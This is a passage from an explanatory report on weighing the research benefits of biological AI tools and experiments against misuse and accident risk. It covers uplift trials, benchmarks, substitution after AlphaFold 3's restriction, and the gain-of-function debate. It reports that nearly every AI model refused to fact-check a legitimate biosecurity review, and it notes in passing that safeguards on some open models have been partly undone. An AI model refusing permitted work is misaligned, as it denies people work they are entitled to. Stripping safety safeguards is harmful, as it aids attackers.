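The trial changed views on catastrophe only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. A small change is reasonable because these forecasts include accidental releases, which would hardly be affected by giving novices help.

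The wide range of forecasts is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the median. In the first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The forecasts were closer together in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the trial result, so some may have moved towards the group without learning anything new about outbreaks.

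Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to suppose that 25% of chatbot users succeeded in a repeat of the trial, compared with 5% of the others. The median forecast then rose to 0.7%. But the forecasters predicted that only 7% of chatbot users would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. Because the earlier panel badly misjudged the speed of AI progress, these predictions about timing deserve less trust than the judgement that a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the risk.

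### From test scores to real-world risk

Companies release new models every few months, far faster than anyone can run eight-week laboratory trials, so they rely mostly on computer-based tests. These give a very different impression from the trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

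*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also finds, across the evidence as a whole, that AI helps substantially with design but provides a low and uncertain gain over the whole chain of steps to an attack. An attacker has to succeed at every step, so a large improvement at one may barely change the probability of a successful attack. The improvement could still matter if that step was the one that stopped most people.

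*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent progress was concentrated in the harder tasks, which in theory are more relevant to real risks. The gains are therefore not just noise, but nobody has established how many expected deaths a given gain corresponds to.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews this field, focusing on what the evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner is a data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefence. Model refusals also hindered his own work on the review. He asked AI agents to check his facts and statistics, but nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, so he gave up and checked the paper himself.

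*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no detailed theoretical model or empirical analysis of how better access to information would raise the risk across the whole chain. Righetti's model, published in 2025, is one of the first such models, and its ranges are widest where data are missing.

### How far estimates of extinction risk differ

The three methods can give vastly different estimates for the same event. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used all three to estimate the risk that biological weapons or engineered pandemics would cause human extinction. Their results are converted here to yearly chances per billion.

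| Method | Yearly chance of extinction, per billion |
|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks | About 220,000 |
| Power law for terrorism | 1,400 |
| Power law for war | 500 |
| Staged model of pandemics from pathogen research | 16 to 800 |

The highest figure is almost 14,000 times the lowest, partly because the methods cover different things. Survey participants estimated the risk up to 2100 (the median was 2%) and could allow for future technology. The power laws assume that the future resembles the past. The staged model covers only pandemics caused by accidents or misuse connected with one kind of research, and it assumes that 1 in 10,000 of these would lead to extinction, a number that Millett and Snyder-Beattie call somewhat arbitrary. The survey was informal, and nobody had checked the participants' skill at forecasting.

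These differences are large enough to reverse a decision. Counting only people alive today, the hypothetical restriction that deprives patients of 1,800 QALYs a year does as much good as harm if it lowers the annual risk of extinction by about six in a billion. That is more than a third of the total risk on the lowest estimate, which would be a large reduction for one rule to achieve, but less than one part in 30,000 of the risk on the survey's estimate.

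Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that when the best guess is extremely low, uncertainty about it usually raises the expected risk. Someone who is 99% sure of the lowest estimate but gives the survey a 1% chance of being right should put the risk at about 2,200 per billion, well over 100 times the lowest estimate. The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of that figure comes from the survey, the weakest of the four sources, and a critic could reasonably dispute giving it even a 1% chance.

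### The missing estimate for biological design tools

Nearly all of these studies concern chatbots, and their results do not carry over to tools that design proteins or genomes. A chatbot mainly explains things, so it could increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. A design tool is most useful to someone who already has laboratory skills, and its main danger is that it could help them design something worse than anything in nature. In Righetti's product of six quantities, the chatbot raises the second and third, while the design tool raises the last two, which trials with novices do not measure.

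Researchers have ranked biological design tools by risk without giving probabilities. Marshall and colleagues describe the Global Risk Index, by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND, which assesses tools by their capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and maturity. Chan and colleagues also sort biological AI into tiers, but they intend the tiers to help coordinate governance and not to serve as a validated quantitative score. A ranking helps a government decide which tools to examine first, but it can't be used to calculate expected value, because a tool in the top tier might add one expected death a year or 10,000.

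The closest thing to an estimate is Righetti's second scenario, in which AI or another technology can also design a virus that an expert panel considers comparable to the one that caused COVID-19. He notes that a biological design tool could provide this ability. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but the assumed number of deaths in an epidemic rises from 2.5 million to 10 million, and the median number of deaths a year rises from 14,000 to 52,000.

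The six experts among his reviewers estimated an even larger difference between the scenarios. Their median for the first scenario was 7,000 deaths a year, 2,000 more than they expected without the AI system. When the system could also design viruses, their median rose to 68,000. Medians from six people are a weak basis for any number, but they suggest that much of the danger comes from the ability to design viruses, which researchers have studied least.

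The scenario describes a possible future, not a demonstrated ability, and it assumes that chatbots have already made many more people capable of an attack. Because the model multiplies its inputs, this assumption greatly increases the estimated deaths from designed viruses. Such viruses make the toll about 3.7 times as high, which adds 38,000 deaths a year to a starting point of 14,000 but only about 5,000 to the current 2,000. The value of restricting a design tool therefore depends on how well developers and governments control chatbots. Chatbots and design tools may also become harder to separate. The Frontier Model Forum expects AI agents to increasingly run several biological tools on a user's behalf (*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, 2026).

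An analyst could use the scenario to make a rough estimate of one tool's risk by guessing the chance that the tool would provide this ability. If that chance is 1%, the tool would add 50 to 380 expected deaths a year, depending on the starting point. The hypothetical restriction that loses patients 1,800 QALYs a year would have to prevent about 60 deaths a year to offset that loss, at 30 QALYs per death. The decision then depends almost entirely on the guess of 1%, and none of these studies provides a better estimate.

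## When researchers and attackers can switch to other tools

The danger a tool adds depends on what an attacker would do without it, and the amount of research lost to a restriction depends on what scientists would do instead. Switching to another tool, supplier, method or country is called substitution. It makes a restriction less harmful to science but also less effective against attackers.

Let B be the research benefit that would disappear if nobody could replace the tool, and R the harm that attackers would cause with it. If researchers recover a share *s* of the benefit by other means, and attackers recover a share *a* of the harm, the restriction

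costs (1 − s)B and gains (1 − a)R.

In the first invented example, the restriction lost 1,800 QALYs a year and gained 3,000. Suppose these figures apply before anyone switches tools, and that people who can easily switch recover 90% of what they lost, while everyone else recovers 10%.

| Who can switch easily | Cost (QALYs a year) | Gain (QALYs a year) | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and attackers | 180 | 300 | +120 |
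| Neither | 1,620 | 2,700 | +1,080 |
| Only researchers | 180 | 2,700 | +2,520 |
| Only attackers | 1,620 | 300 | −1,320 |

If researchers and attackers recover the same share of what they lose under a restriction by switching to other tools, the research loss and the security gain shrink in proportion, so whichever was larger stays larger. Switching can still make the restriction not worth running, because vetting staff and secure computers cost about as much whether or not people switch. If that expense is equivalent to 200 QALYs a year, the restriction has a net loss of 80 QALYs a year when everyone switches easily, but a net gain of 880 when nobody can.

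If the shares differ, the restriction is worthwhile (leaving aside the expense of running it) when

(1 − a) ÷ (1 − s) > B ÷ R.

In this example *B* ÷ *R* is 0.6, so if researchers recover half of their loss, the break-even value of *a* is 70%. Small errors matter most when switching is easy. For example, raising *s* from 90% to 95% halves the loss researchers are left with.

### Irreplaceable for science, useless to restrict

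Opponents of a restriction may argue that scientists have no substitute for a tool but attackers do, so restricting it is pointless. This assumes a low *s* and a high *a*, the only combination in the table that makes the restriction harmful. But if the attackers' substitute is an open copy of the tool, scientists can download it too. Supporters can make the opposite mistake by assuming that researchers will easily find another tool and attackers won't. Replacing the opponents' assumptions with the supporters' changes the result from a loss of 1,320 QALYs to a gain of 2,520, even if both sides agree on how valuable and dangerous the tool is.

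A restriction can hinder one group more than the other if only one of them has a substitute. Attackers may switch more easily because they need less. A known pathogen might serve an attacker's purpose, whereas a drug developer needs a molecule that does not exist yet. Attackers can also ignore the law and use stolen model weights, but a drug company that did so would risk its patents and reputation.

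Researchers may be able to switch tools more easily than attackers because they can work openly. They can ask colleagues for help, buy equipment without arousing suspicion and apply for vetted access. A narrow restriction on virus data also hinders few researchers, because most biologists never need the data and those who do can apply to use them. An attacker who needs the same data has fewer options.

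Anyone who claims that only researchers or only attackers can switch to another tool should be able to name that tool and explain why the other group can't use it.

### What researchers did without AlphaFold 3

The best-documented case of researchers replacing a restricted biological tool began in May 2024, when Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code. Unlike AlphaFold 2, which mainly predicts protein structures, AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Scientists could use it only through a website that limited what they could submit. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper, told GEN Biotechnology that this was a big step backwards. AlphaFold 2's open code had let other scientists build their own servers, run predictions in bulk and adapt the method to particular kinds of protein.

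Some researchers worked around the limits of the AlphaFold3 server. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) describes entering the server's predictions in a blind international contest. When a protein complex was too large for the server, Elofsson cut it into overlapping pieces and joined the predictions. When the server did not offer the right small molecule, he ran the prediction with the most similar one available and then fitted the right one in its place.

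Older software was also a good substitute for part of the work. On a 0-to-1 scale of accuracy in predicting protein complexes, the AlphaFold 3 server averaged 0.53 and a standard version of AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.46. But when another team had AlphaFold 2 generate many more candidate structures, the difference disappeared. Researchers could therefore use extra computing to make up for some of what they lost without AlphaFold 3, but not for work on drug molecules and RNA, which AlphaFold 2 cannot handle.

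Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 in November 2024. BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* notes that access to the weights was still controlled and the terms still excluded commercial use. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*, the restrictions had by then started a global race to build a version that companies could use. The MIT team released its version, Boltz-1, that same month, about six months after the AlphaFold 3 paper.

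*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2025) compared Boltz-1 with AlphaFold 3 on 541 recent structures and 66 from an earlier contest. AlphaFold 3 did slightly better overall, probably because it handled DNA and RNA better. The differences on proteins and drug-like molecules were small enough to be due to chance. The team later added a step to Boltz-1 that corrects physically impossible structures. With that step, 97% of its predictions passed a set of physical checks, compared with about 58% for AlphaFold 3.

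The open models took longer to catch up on harder problems. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* found that AlphaFold 3 generally beat two reproductions, Boltz-1 and Chai-1, at predicting how antibodies and immune-cell receptors recognise their targets, which matters for vaccine design. An older specialised program matched AlphaFold 3 on the receptors. In 2025, *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* introduced an open model that narrowed the gap. The Chinese company ByteDance released Protenix-v1 in February 2026, 21 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), ByteDance claims Protenix-v1 is the first open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 across diverse benchmarks under comparable conditions.

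These dates allow a rough estimate of *s*. Suppose that AlphaFold 3 would have been useful for five years. Suppose also that researchers kept half of its benefit for the first six months, through the website and older software, then 90% for the next 15 months, and all of it from then on. They lost

(6 × 0.5) + (15 × 0.1) = 4.5 months of benefit out of 60,

so *s* is about 93%. If a better tool would have replaced AlphaFold 3 after two years, the same 4.5 months are 19% of the benefit, and *s* falls to 81%. The shares are guesses, and they leave out the work of building the replacements. Boltz-1 needed only about a quarter of the computing used to train AlphaFold 3, but several teams spent months on software that already existed.

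Anyone can download the open copies, so an attacker who wanted AlphaFold 3 could have switched about as soon as researchers did. Researchers recovered quickly partly because Google DeepMind had published a detailed description of its method. Wohlwend and colleagues started from that description and trained their model on a public archive of protein structures. A model whose developer kept the method secret would be harder to copy, and one that depended on unpublished measurements of dangerous viruses would be harder still. Restricting such data should therefore hold attackers back for longer than restricting weights alone, but it would also delay virologists for longer.

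### How far open models trail closed ones

For general-purpose models, analysts directly measure how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights were released a month earlier, but the lag grows daily until the next open release.

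Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag for open models of four months in general ability in early 2026, and of six to seven months in cyber ability in October. The lag is not always longer in cyber. In July, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that a leading Chinese open model was about six months behind in general ability but only about four in cyber.

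None of these figures measures performance on biological tasks. The model answered more of CAISI's sensitive biological questions than US models did, but the test scored willingness and detail, not accuracy. In a more relevant evaluation, the nonprofit SaferAI found the same model a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biological tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Researchers have partly undone the safeguards on some open models, so attackers may be able to switch even to an open model that refuses dangerous requests.

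Keeping attackers a few months behind the leading models can still have value if each new generation of models is more dangerous. If expected annual deaths from misuse of the leading models rise by 100 every year, a six-month lag prevents 50 expected deaths a year for as long as the growth and the lag continue. A three-month lag prevents 25.

The lag also limits what researchers lose, since a biologist can try an open model when a closed one refuses a question. This matters to a growing number of biologists. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialised AI tools like AlphaFold.

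### How terrorists responded to metal detectors

Direct evidence on how attackers switch comes from other kinds of terrorism. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that hijackings fell after the detectors were installed, but assassinations and other hostage attacks rose. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* describes the shift from hijackings to kidnappings and similarly complex attacks as one for one.

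Enders and Sandler also found that some types of attack were complements, meaning they tended to rise and fall together. Blocking one may then reduce the other, so a restriction could prevent harm beyond its direct effect.

The evidence behind such findings is thin. A systematic review of counter-terrorism measures, summarised by Public Safety Canada, found almost no high-quality evaluations. It concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings but may lead terrorists to use other methods.

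Even if every prevented attack is replaced by another, *a* is not necessarily 100%, because it is a share of the harm, not of the attacks. In Righetti's model, releasing a virus causes 500,000 expected deaths (a one in five chance of 2.5 million). If a thwarted attacker instead plants a bomb that kills 100 people, the bomb causes 0.02% of that harm.

Switching to another pathogen would preserve much more of the harm. In the same model, an epidemic of a designed virus kills four times as many people as an epidemic of a natural one, so an attacker who switches to a natural virus would still cause about 25% of the harm if both are equally likely to spread. The value of *a* could be close to zero or close to 100%, depending on what attackers want. The hijackers of the 1970s often wanted hostages and publicity, which they could also get by kidnapping. Someone determined to cause an epidemic has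 fewer alternatives, but most of them are also biological.

### Skilled and unskilled attackers

An attacker's skill affects whether they can use a design tool and whether they need one. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that novices are unlikely to use today's tools successfully because they lack the necessary biology and programming skills. He also notes that thousands of people can already make viruses without AI. Restricting a design tool would not remove that ability, though it might stop these people from making something worse than a known virus.

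Chan and colleagues expect AI to help states relatively less than other attackers because states already have high capabilities, although a small improvement to a state's capabilities could matter more. They add that insiders at legitimate institutions can bypass checks on identity and authorisation. Restricting access does little to stop either group, because a state can train its own model and an insider may be an approved user.

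That leaves people who have enough skill to use a finished tool but not enough to build or replace one. Suppose that states account for half of R and would recover 95% of their share, trained groups account for 40% and would recover half, and novices account for 10% and would recover a tenth. Then

a = (0.5 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 68.5%.

In this invented example, the restriction removes 31.5% of the harm. Nearly two thirds of that reduction comes from the trained groups, so an estimate that covers only novices or only states could mislead.

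The balance could change if chatbots become able to run design tools for novices, which Halstead thinks is possible. Novices would then account for more of R, and because they have few other options, restricting the design tool would prevent a larger share of the harm.

### The marginal-risk test

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a way to assess what open AI models add to a danger. An analyst specifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence of additional risk, asks how easily defences could adapt to it, and states any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found that much of the earlier research on misuse had not made this full comparison. For example, showing that a chatbot gives out dangerous information proves little if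 a search engine gives out the same information.

The test's marginal risk is (1 − a)R in the formula, the harm left after subtracting what attackers could do without the tool. Using marginal risk keeps analysts from attributing to a tool all the harm from every attack in which someone might use it.

Critics object that many small increments can add up. Suppose that each new tool raises the risk by 5% compared with the tools already available. Every release looks minor, but after 20 of them the risk is

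1.05^20 = 2.65 times its original level.

One remedy is to compare every tool with a fixed starting point, such as the technology available in 2023, but this can exaggerate what a new restriction would achieve. If 19 tools are already public, restricting only the 20th would remove about 5% of the risk at that point, while a rule in force from the beginning could have prevented 62% of that risk.

An analyst deciding whether to restrict one tool should use its marginal risk, while a government setting a rule for all future tools should use the cumulative risk. The same applies to research benefits, because judging 20 small improvements one at a time could greatly understate what science would lose if a rule withheld them all.

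The test can also go wrong when several developers apply it separately. If two companies have equally dangerous tools, each can correctly say that its own release adds no risk as long as the other releases its tool. Both then release, although they could have prevented the harm if neither had.

### How many developers and countries take part

Restricting one tool is less effective when equivalents remain available. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Halstead points out that leading biological tools are relatively cheap to build, so voluntary rules for them need cooperation from many more developers than voluntary rules for chatbots do. A strict national law could also lead developers to move abroad.

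Suppose a dangerous tool has ten equivalents, and an attacker has a 30% chance of being able to obtain and use any particular one, while a researcher has a 60% chance. If *n* equivalents remain outside the rule and these chances are independent, attackers can still cause 1 − 0.7^n of the harm and researchers still get 1 − 0.4^n of the benefit. The results below use the same B and R as before.

| Equivalents outside the rule | Cost (QALYs a year) | Gain (QALYs a year) | Net result |
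|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Under 1 | 85 | +85 |
| 5 | 18 | 504 | +486 |
| 2 | 288 | 1,470 | +1,182 |
| 1 | 720 | 2,100 | +1,380 |
| 0 | 1,800 | 3,000 | +1,200 |

Most of the gain comes from covering the last few equivalent tools. Covering the first five adds about 420 QALYs, and covering the other five adds about 2,500. A country that acts first may therefore see little benefit and wrongly conclude that the rule can't work. But research losses also rise steeply at the end. Covering the last tool prevents another 900 QALYs of harm but gives up another 1,080 QALYs of research benefit, so in this example it is better to leave that tool unrestricted.

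Assuming the chances are independent probably makes partial coverage look less effective than it is. A person who lacks the skill to use one alternative tool may be unable to use any of them. If the same 70% of attackers could not use any of the alternatives, the rule would gain 2,100 QALYs even if it covered none of the ten.

The number of developers who must cooperate may also be much smaller than 1,107, because most biological tools present little danger. The effect of a restriction depends on who makes the dangerous tools and whether they have already published them. If good equivalents are already public, a restriction may come too late. Attackers may also be able to switch suppliers. Halstead notes that some DNA synthesis companies do not screen orders, so a buyer refused by one company can try another.

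### Laboratory methods as substitutes

Experiments can also replace a model's output. Biologists worked out protein structures in the laboratory long before AlphaFold, and they can find a useful protein by testing many variants instead of using a model to design one. Chan and colleagues describe experiments that measured how mutations in the spike protein affect the COVID-19 virus's ability to escape immunity, which protein models are also used to predict.

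Suppose a design tool finds a suitable protein in two weeks for $5,000, and laboratory screening finds an equally good one in four months for $50,000. A team that loses access to the tool can still get a suitable protein, but about three and a half months later and for $45,000 more. A large drug company could accept the delay and expense, but a small university group might abandon the project. The value of *s* therefore varies between laboratories, and an average based on well-funded ones would understate the loss.

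Attackers can turn to experiments too, but laboratory work requires materials, equipment and time, and each gives the authorities another chance to notice. Legitimate researchers can therefore usually replace a restricted tool with experiments more easily than lone attackers can. A state programme with its own laboratories has much less to fear from discovery.

Restricting a model that predicts the effects of mutations may also force some virologists to make and test more variants themselves. When those experiments involve live, dangerous viruses, they add a risk of accidents, which the analyst should subtract from the restriction's benefit.

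## Why neither side produces rigorous numbers

Few analysts have compared the benefits and risks of restricting biological research in one calculation. The dispute over gain-of-function research is the fullest test of whether numbers can settle such a question, because people on both sides published estimates and the US government paid for an independent study.

The dispute began with H5N1 bird flu, which has killed many of the people known to have caught it but does not spread easily between people. In 2012 Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam and a group in Wisconsin published experiments that had produced strains able to spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters hoped the results would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in nature, while critics feared that a worker would catch such a strain and carry it out of the laboratory.

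### Opposite answers from the same accident records

The best-known estimate came from two public health researchers who supported the 2014 funding pause. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied three quantities:

expected deaths = chance that a worker becomes infected × chance that the infection spreads worldwide × deaths in the pandemic.

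US laboratories had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Estimates of the chance of worldwide spread ran from 5% to 60%. If the virus then infected 24% to 38% of seven billion people and killed 1% to 60% of them, between 17 million and 1.6 billion people would die. Multiplying these figures gives, after a correction in 2015, 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The range is wide mainly because the assumed fatality rate varies 60-fold.

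Even the 0.2% figure is less certain than it seems. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used records from one NIH institute's laboratories, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. At that rate, a laboratory with ten full-time workers would have roughly a 10% chance of an infection each year, about 50 times the 0.2% figure.

Fouchier started from the same national reports in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015). He estimated that his laboratory would have an infection less than once in a million years, and one that spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. The table breaks down the difference between his figures and Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

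| Fouchier's adjustment | Lowers the chance by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only viruses (no infections reported, so he used one as a ceiling) | 4 | National reports |
| Counting the 10 people with access to his laboratory, not the average of about 34 | 3.4 | National reports |
| Airtight cabinets, training, protective equipment and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinating workers | 2.9 | Flu vaccine efficacy of about 65% |
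| Giving antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Drug efficacy of about 80% |
| **All adjustments to the chance of infection** | **about 2,000** | |
| Less virus shed by a vaccinated, treated worker | 100 | Assumption, citing clinical studies |
| Quarantine, which cuts contacts from about 100 to one or none | 100 | Laboratory policy |
| Poorer spread in people, because the virus has adapted to ferrets | 2 | Assumption |
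| **All adjustments to the chance of spread** | **20,000** | |

Together the adjustments lower the estimated probability of a pandemic by a factor of about 40 million. The three round factors of 10, 100 and 100 account for most of this, and without them the two sides would differ by a factor of about 400.

Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed nearly every row in their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015). By a standard statistical rule, even with no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 2,044, or 0.15%, only slightly below their own 0.2%. They also accused Fouchier of double counting the protection from vaccines and prompt treatment, because many of the workers in the accident records already had both. They estimated from clinical data that drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker five to eight times less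 infectious, not 100 times.

A further problem is that Fouchier multiplied his safeguards together as if each would work or fail separately. Quarantine and antiviral drugs both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Suppose that staff miss one infection in ten, and that a missed infection spreads as easily as it would without any safeguards. The chance of spread is then

(0.9 × 0.0001) + (0.1 × 1) = about 0.1

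of its original level, so the two factors of 100 reduce the risk about tenfold instead of 10,000-fold. The one in ten is invented, but missed exposures are a real problem. In three incidents at US government laboratories in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of high containment because they wrongly believed it was harmless.

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, preferred the 0.2% infection rate, but showed that the research would look dangerous even at Fouchier's rate of one in a million. He assumed that 30 laboratories would do the work for ten years. The chance of at least one infection outside a laboratory is then

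1 − (1 − 0.000001)^300 = 0.03%.

At an infection rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year, the chance of at least one infection in 300 laboratory-years is 45%. Klotz then assumed a 10% chance that an infection would start a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did. At Fouchier's infection rate, these assumptions give 4,200 expected deaths over the 300 laboratory-years, or 14 per laboratory-year.

In *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), Fouchier objected that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories had done such work. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites a later count of 14 laboratories by 2017. The number of laboratories hardly affects Klotz's estimate of 14 deaths per laboratory-year, because he multiplies by it and then divides by it. The important disagreement is over the chance of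 spread, which Klotz put at one in ten and Fouchier at about one in 100,000. Fouchier conceded that his tenfold reduction for better equipment and training was an assumption that needed more analysis, and that workers have no ready vaccine against some bird flus.

None of the three calculations includes the benefits of the research, although one of Fouchier's assumptions affects those benefits. If ferret-adapted strains spread poorly in people, the experiments are safer, but their results are also a worse guide to which natural strains threaten people. In Lipsitch and Inglesby's example, only a quarter of the strains are dangerous to humans, so the risk is a quarter of their estimate, but at least three in four warnings based on the experiments are false alarms. Fouchier had already responded to this kind of objection, arguing that animal results can still teach scientists how viruses spread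 if they check the results before applying them to people.

### The $1.1 million study

The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a policy analysis firm in Maryland, to assess the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research in eight months. According to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*, the contract was worth $1.1 million and the report had 1,001 pages. Gryphon used one method for the risks and another for the benefits, which its lead investigator described in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016).

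For accidents, Gryphon built a quantitative model of how equipment and people fail, how an infection starts a local outbreak, and how the outbreak spreads. It reported the results mainly as comparisons. For example, it estimated that work with the SARS virus at biosafety level 3 was about 3% as likely to infect someone as work with seasonal flu at level 2.

In a second presentation a month later, Casagrande explained why the team could not give a rigorous figure for absolute risk. Most laboratory accidents start with human error, but the team found almost no data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes, apart from some on animal bites, so it had to borrow error rates from other industries. If the real rates are ten times as high as the borrowed ones, working with either of two viruses handled in the same way is ten times as dangerous as estimated, but the ratio between their risks is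 unchanged. A comparison of two risks can therefore be fairly reliable even when the estimate of each risk is not.

But a ratio cannot be weighed against lives saved. Casagrande asked whether a hundredfold increase from a low level would be reason enough to refuse funding, but there was no agreed standard for answering that. He thought much of the dispute came from different views of how much risk is acceptable. Millett and Snyder-Beattie nevertheless read the study as implying a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance that an accident in this research in the United States would cause a pandemic, a 50-fold range.

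The assessment of deliberate misuse was semi-quantitative. The team listed past thefts, attacks and sabotage, decided which could plausibly happen at such a laboratory, and calculated how often they would have to happen to be as dangerous as accidents. This break-even rate was one covert infection of a member of the public every 50 to 200 years. Casagrande thought past incidents made the rate plausible enough to give misuse as much attention as accidents. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled the accident risk to allow for misuse, which treats the break-even rate as an estimate of the actual rate.

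The study described benefits only in words. After reviewing the literature and interviewing researchers, Gryphon judged some experiments critical for a purpose, such as developing new antiviral drugs, and found that others had alternatives. It did not estimate how many lives the experiments would save. Greene and Casagrande (2022), in *A Simple Benefit Assessment Framework to Support Decisions on Human Pathogen Research*, explain why such estimates are rare. Making one requires predicting whether a project will succeed, whether anyone will use the result, and how economic and political conditions will affect that use. They add that experts are also bad at predicting these things in words rather than numbers, and that outsiders find verbal judgements harder to check.

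The choice of interviewees may have made the benefits look larger. David Relman, a microbiologist, asked whether Gryphon had spoken to researchers who avoid gain-of-function work. A team member replied that everyone interviewed did both kinds of research, and that researchers who used only the alternatives had shown little interest in taking part. Thomas Inglesby told the same meeting that the study overstated the benefits and mostly reflected the views of supporters.

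Other critics also disputed the risk estimates. Steve Eubank of Virginia Tech warned that treating related events as independent could make the risk look too high or too low. Fouchier complained that the study ignored the extra precautions at laboratories like his. *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) covers only the chapter on accidents because Klotz had less than a month to comment on about 1,000 pages.

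The study was meant for the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. In NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2016), a working group calls the study thorough and rigorous overall but notes that it does not express risks and benefits in comparable terms. The group also disliked the frequent comparison with the 1918 flu, which was so dangerous that almost anything else looks acceptable beside it. The comparison also proved unstable, since by February Gryphon had accounted for people's current immunity to the 1918 strain and ranked a later pandemic strain as riskier.

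The NSABB used the study to identify which experiments raised concern, not to calculate whether they were worthwhile. Its working group concluded that only a small subset of studies needed extra oversight, and said reviewers should approve these only if the benefits justified the risks and no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The group did not say how many expected deaths a given benefit would justify. The board adopted its final recommendations in May 2016. The case-by-case review that eventually replaced the pause left the weighing to officials' judgement.

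### Can anyone quantify basic research in advance?

The microbiologist Ronald Atlas has argued that nobody can quantify the benefits of basic research in advance, because scientists do not know what they will find. He is largely right about single projects. If a project has a 1% chance of leading to a treatment worth 10,000 QALYs, its expected value is 100 QALYs. But 99 in 100 such projects produce no treatment, so the outcome of one project is little evidence of whether the 1% estimate was correct.

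The same uncertainty shrinks when an analyst looks at many projects. If 1,000 independent projects each have a 1% chance, they will usually yield between 4 and 16 treatments. With 100,000 projects, the usual range is about 940 to 1,060. An analyst can therefore estimate how many treatments would be lost to a 10% cut in research without knowing which projects would have succeeded. Williams's study of the Celera genes measured the average effect of restricted access in this way, although nobody could have said in 2001 which gene would lead to a diagnostic test.

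Averages are less useful for judging a restriction that affects few projects. If a restriction stops 20 projects that each had a 1% chance of leading to a treatment, there is an 82% chance that none would have. The expected loss is still 2,000 QALYs if these projects resemble the ones used to calculate the average, but people on both sides of the gain-of-function debate would deny that they do. Supporters consider the experiments unusually valuable, while critics think safer methods would produce more useful results. Averages are also less reliable when most of the value comes from one project in 10,000, because even a large sample may contain no such project.

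Lipsitch and Inglesby give another answer to the argument from unpredictability, which is that money withheld from a risky experiment can pay for other research that may also lead to surprises. Unexpected benefits are a reason to fund science in general, but they favour a particular experiment only if it is more likely than the alternatives to produce them. This answer is weaker for a restriction on an AI tool, because the restriction may slow a whole field without freeing any money.

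### What makes benefits hard to count

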